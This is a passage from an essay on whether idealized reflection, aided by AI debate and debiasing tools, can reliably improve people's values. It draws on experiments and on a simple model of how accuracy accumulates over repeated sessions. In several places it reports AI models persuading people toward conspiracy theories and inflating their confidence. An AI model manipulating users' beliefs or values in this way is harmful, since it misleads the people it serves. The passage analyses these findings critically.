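This would correct Fred's mistake about the box. But someone can't work out from facts alone how to weigh loyalty against fairness, or a strong intuition against an elegant theory. The order in which they learn the facts may also matter. Suppose a novel turns most of its readers into egoists without misinforming them. An altruist who reads it early might interpret later facts differently from one who reads it last.

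A person who knew everything would hardly be human. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light and can't explain why. The ordinary Carlsmith would prefer happy puppies. It's unclear whether the huge mind has seen something valuable or has just become alien to him.

#### Use the person's own views about how to reflect

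A person might trust her judgment when she is calm or after a fair debate. But people have conflicting views about reflection too, and these may depend on the weather or on what they have just read. People can also be wrong about how to reflect. For example, someone happy to stare at any hypnotic pattern on a screen might regret it if she understood what it would do to her.

#### Use the procedure that the idealized person would approve

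Stability can't show that reflection has gone well, because the test is circular and too easy to satisfy. A person brainwashed into wanting only paperclips may well approve of the brainwashing, since it led her to value paperclips.

Carlsmith discusses one test for distinguishing persuasion from insight. If a method of persuasion would have worked whatever its content, that counts against it. Experiments in which the same AI argues for opposite sides apply this test. The AI in the conspiracy studies largely failed, while the judges in the COVID-19 experiment did somewhat better, because they gave up wrong answers more readily than right ones.

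However, the test isn't decisive. People love their home towns partly because they happened to grow up there, and few would call that brainwashing. And the egoist novel might work only because of its particular content and still be a trap.

Carlsmith allows that many reflection procedures may lead to similar values, and that even if they don't, the results may have a lot in common. For example, hardly any plausible version of him would devote its life to eating bricks. He concludes that people can treat their idealized selves as advisers, but will still have to decide for themselves which ones to follow.

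How much the results of reflection would have in common is partly an empirical question. Critics of extrapolated volition expect little overlap. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who wants to know how a mathematical game ends. The hunter-gatherer wouldn't understand the computer scientist's concern, so learning more had changed what there was to care about. But the two might still agree about pain, friendship and their children. No experiment has taken similar people through months of reflection in different orders, or with different helpers, and compared where they ended up.

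### How well the replies hold up

#### Ideal reflection is not a ten-minute chat

The best reason not to treat the experiments as a refutation of these proposals is that they tested only brief reflection. Kneer's participants had to wait at most a minute, and few of the conversations with AI lasted longer than ten. Schwitzgebel and Cushman were surprised by their own results and still doubt that the order of the cases would change the verdicts of the most eminent writers on the trolley problem.

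But the philosophers in that experiment had years of training, and that extra time on the subject didn't visibly protect them. If ideal reflection is so different from anything people have tried that bad results don't count against it, good results can't count in its favour either. The reply also does little to defend the long reflection or AI decision tools, which would involve real people with limited patience.

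A more modest version of the proposal idealizes a person in small steps. In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, Christiano suggests starting with obvious improvements, such as removing the threat of extinction, and letting each slightly improved version of the person approve the next step. This avoids handing everything to an incomprehensible mind at once. He grants that even simple steps involve value judgments, and that early ones can change the balance between a person's conflicting desires. No experiment has tested such steps, though one could test a few of them.

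#### Small effects may accumulate

A small improvement repeated a hundred times could become a large one, and the semester of critical-thinking practice shows that months of work can achieve much more than a single session. Whether improvements accumulate depends on how often an aid corrects mistakes and how often it causes them. Let *p* be the chance that a session corrects a wrong answer, and *q* the chance that it spoils a right one. If these chances never change, the share of right answers will settle at:

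*p* / (*p* + *q*)

In the COVID-19 experiment, debates led judges with mainstream views to correct about 43.3% of their wrong first answers and abandon about 13.4% of their right ones. If those rates held, repeated debates would raise accuracy from 64% to about 76%, with most of the gain in the first two or three sessions. The single adviser led judges to correct 42% of their wrong answers and abandon 36% of their right ones, so repeated sessions at those rates would lower accuracy from 63% to about 54%.

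Real debates about the same claim would soon run out of new arguments, so these figures are only an illustration. But they show that repetition can improve answers only up to a limit, and that it makes them worse if the aid turns too many right answers into wrong ones. Batista and Griffiths showed that confidence can also build up without any improvement in the answers. And the evidence that one session prepares people for the next is weak, since neither BIT nor Rani and colleagues found any carry-over to new problems.

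On a moral question, nobody can measure *p* or *q*. People could go through hundreds of sessions, all feeling that they were making progress, with no way to check whether they were.

#### Better aids are possible

AI debiasing could almost certainly work better than it did in these experiments, because many of them used models that are now old, and specific questions seem to work better than general ones. But a more capable model isn't automatically a better guide to reflection. In the conspiracy studies, some of the newer models were more persuasive than GPT-4o both when arguing for conspiracy theories and when arguing against them. GPT-5.2 mostly wouldn't promote the theories, which shows that developers can make a model resist this kind of misuse.

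That solution works because the developers and the model can usually identify which conspiracy theories are false. On a disputed moral question, a model that refused to argue for the "wrong" side would be imposing its own answer. An aid for moral reflection would have to help people without relying on a known right answer. The most promising evidence for this comes from Li and colleagues, whose AI made more people change position without moving them in any particular direction on average. This shows that the AI wasn't pushing everyone the same way, but it doesn't show that the people who changed position improved their views.

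#### Lower confidence is useful when a decision can wait

This reply needs the least from reflection, because people only have to notice that they might be wrong, not reach the right answer. Suppose an irreversible plan would bring a benefit of 10 if it is right and a loss of 90 if it is wrong, while waiting would bring neither. Someone who is 95% sure the plan is right should go ahead, since the expected value is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = 5. If an aid lowers her confidence to 80%, the expected value falls to −10, and she should wait even though she still thinks the plan is probably right.

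She should go ahead only if her confidence is above *L* / (*G* + *L*), where *G* is the benefit and *L* is the loss. Here that threshold is 90%. The worse the possible loss, the more a small drop in confidence matters. This fits Yudkowsky's advice to leave options open when the result of reflection is unpredictable. Leaving options open is also the main attraction of the long reflection.

The older experiments support this reply. People who wrote down reasons against their answers became better calibrated even though their answers hardly changed, and trained business students were less confident about the race. But many AI aids have had the opposite effect. In the experiments by Sun and colleagues, seeing an AI's answer raised people's confidence more than their accuracy, and people in the film experiments almost stopped saying "I don't know". A society that used such aids to prepare for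 an irreversible decision might well make that decision sooner.

Waiting can also cause losses. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that rapid AI progress could force people to make some lasting decisions before they have had time to think or have much better AI to help them. If waiting would bring a loss of 20 in the example, the person who is 80% sure should go ahead, because the expected loss from doing so is only 10.

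Doubt may also make people easier to steer. The Socratic dialogues in *Beyond argumentation* had most of their effect on people who weren't very confident to begin with. If an aid makes people less sure of their values and the decision is delayed, whoever talks to them next may have more influence over what they choose.
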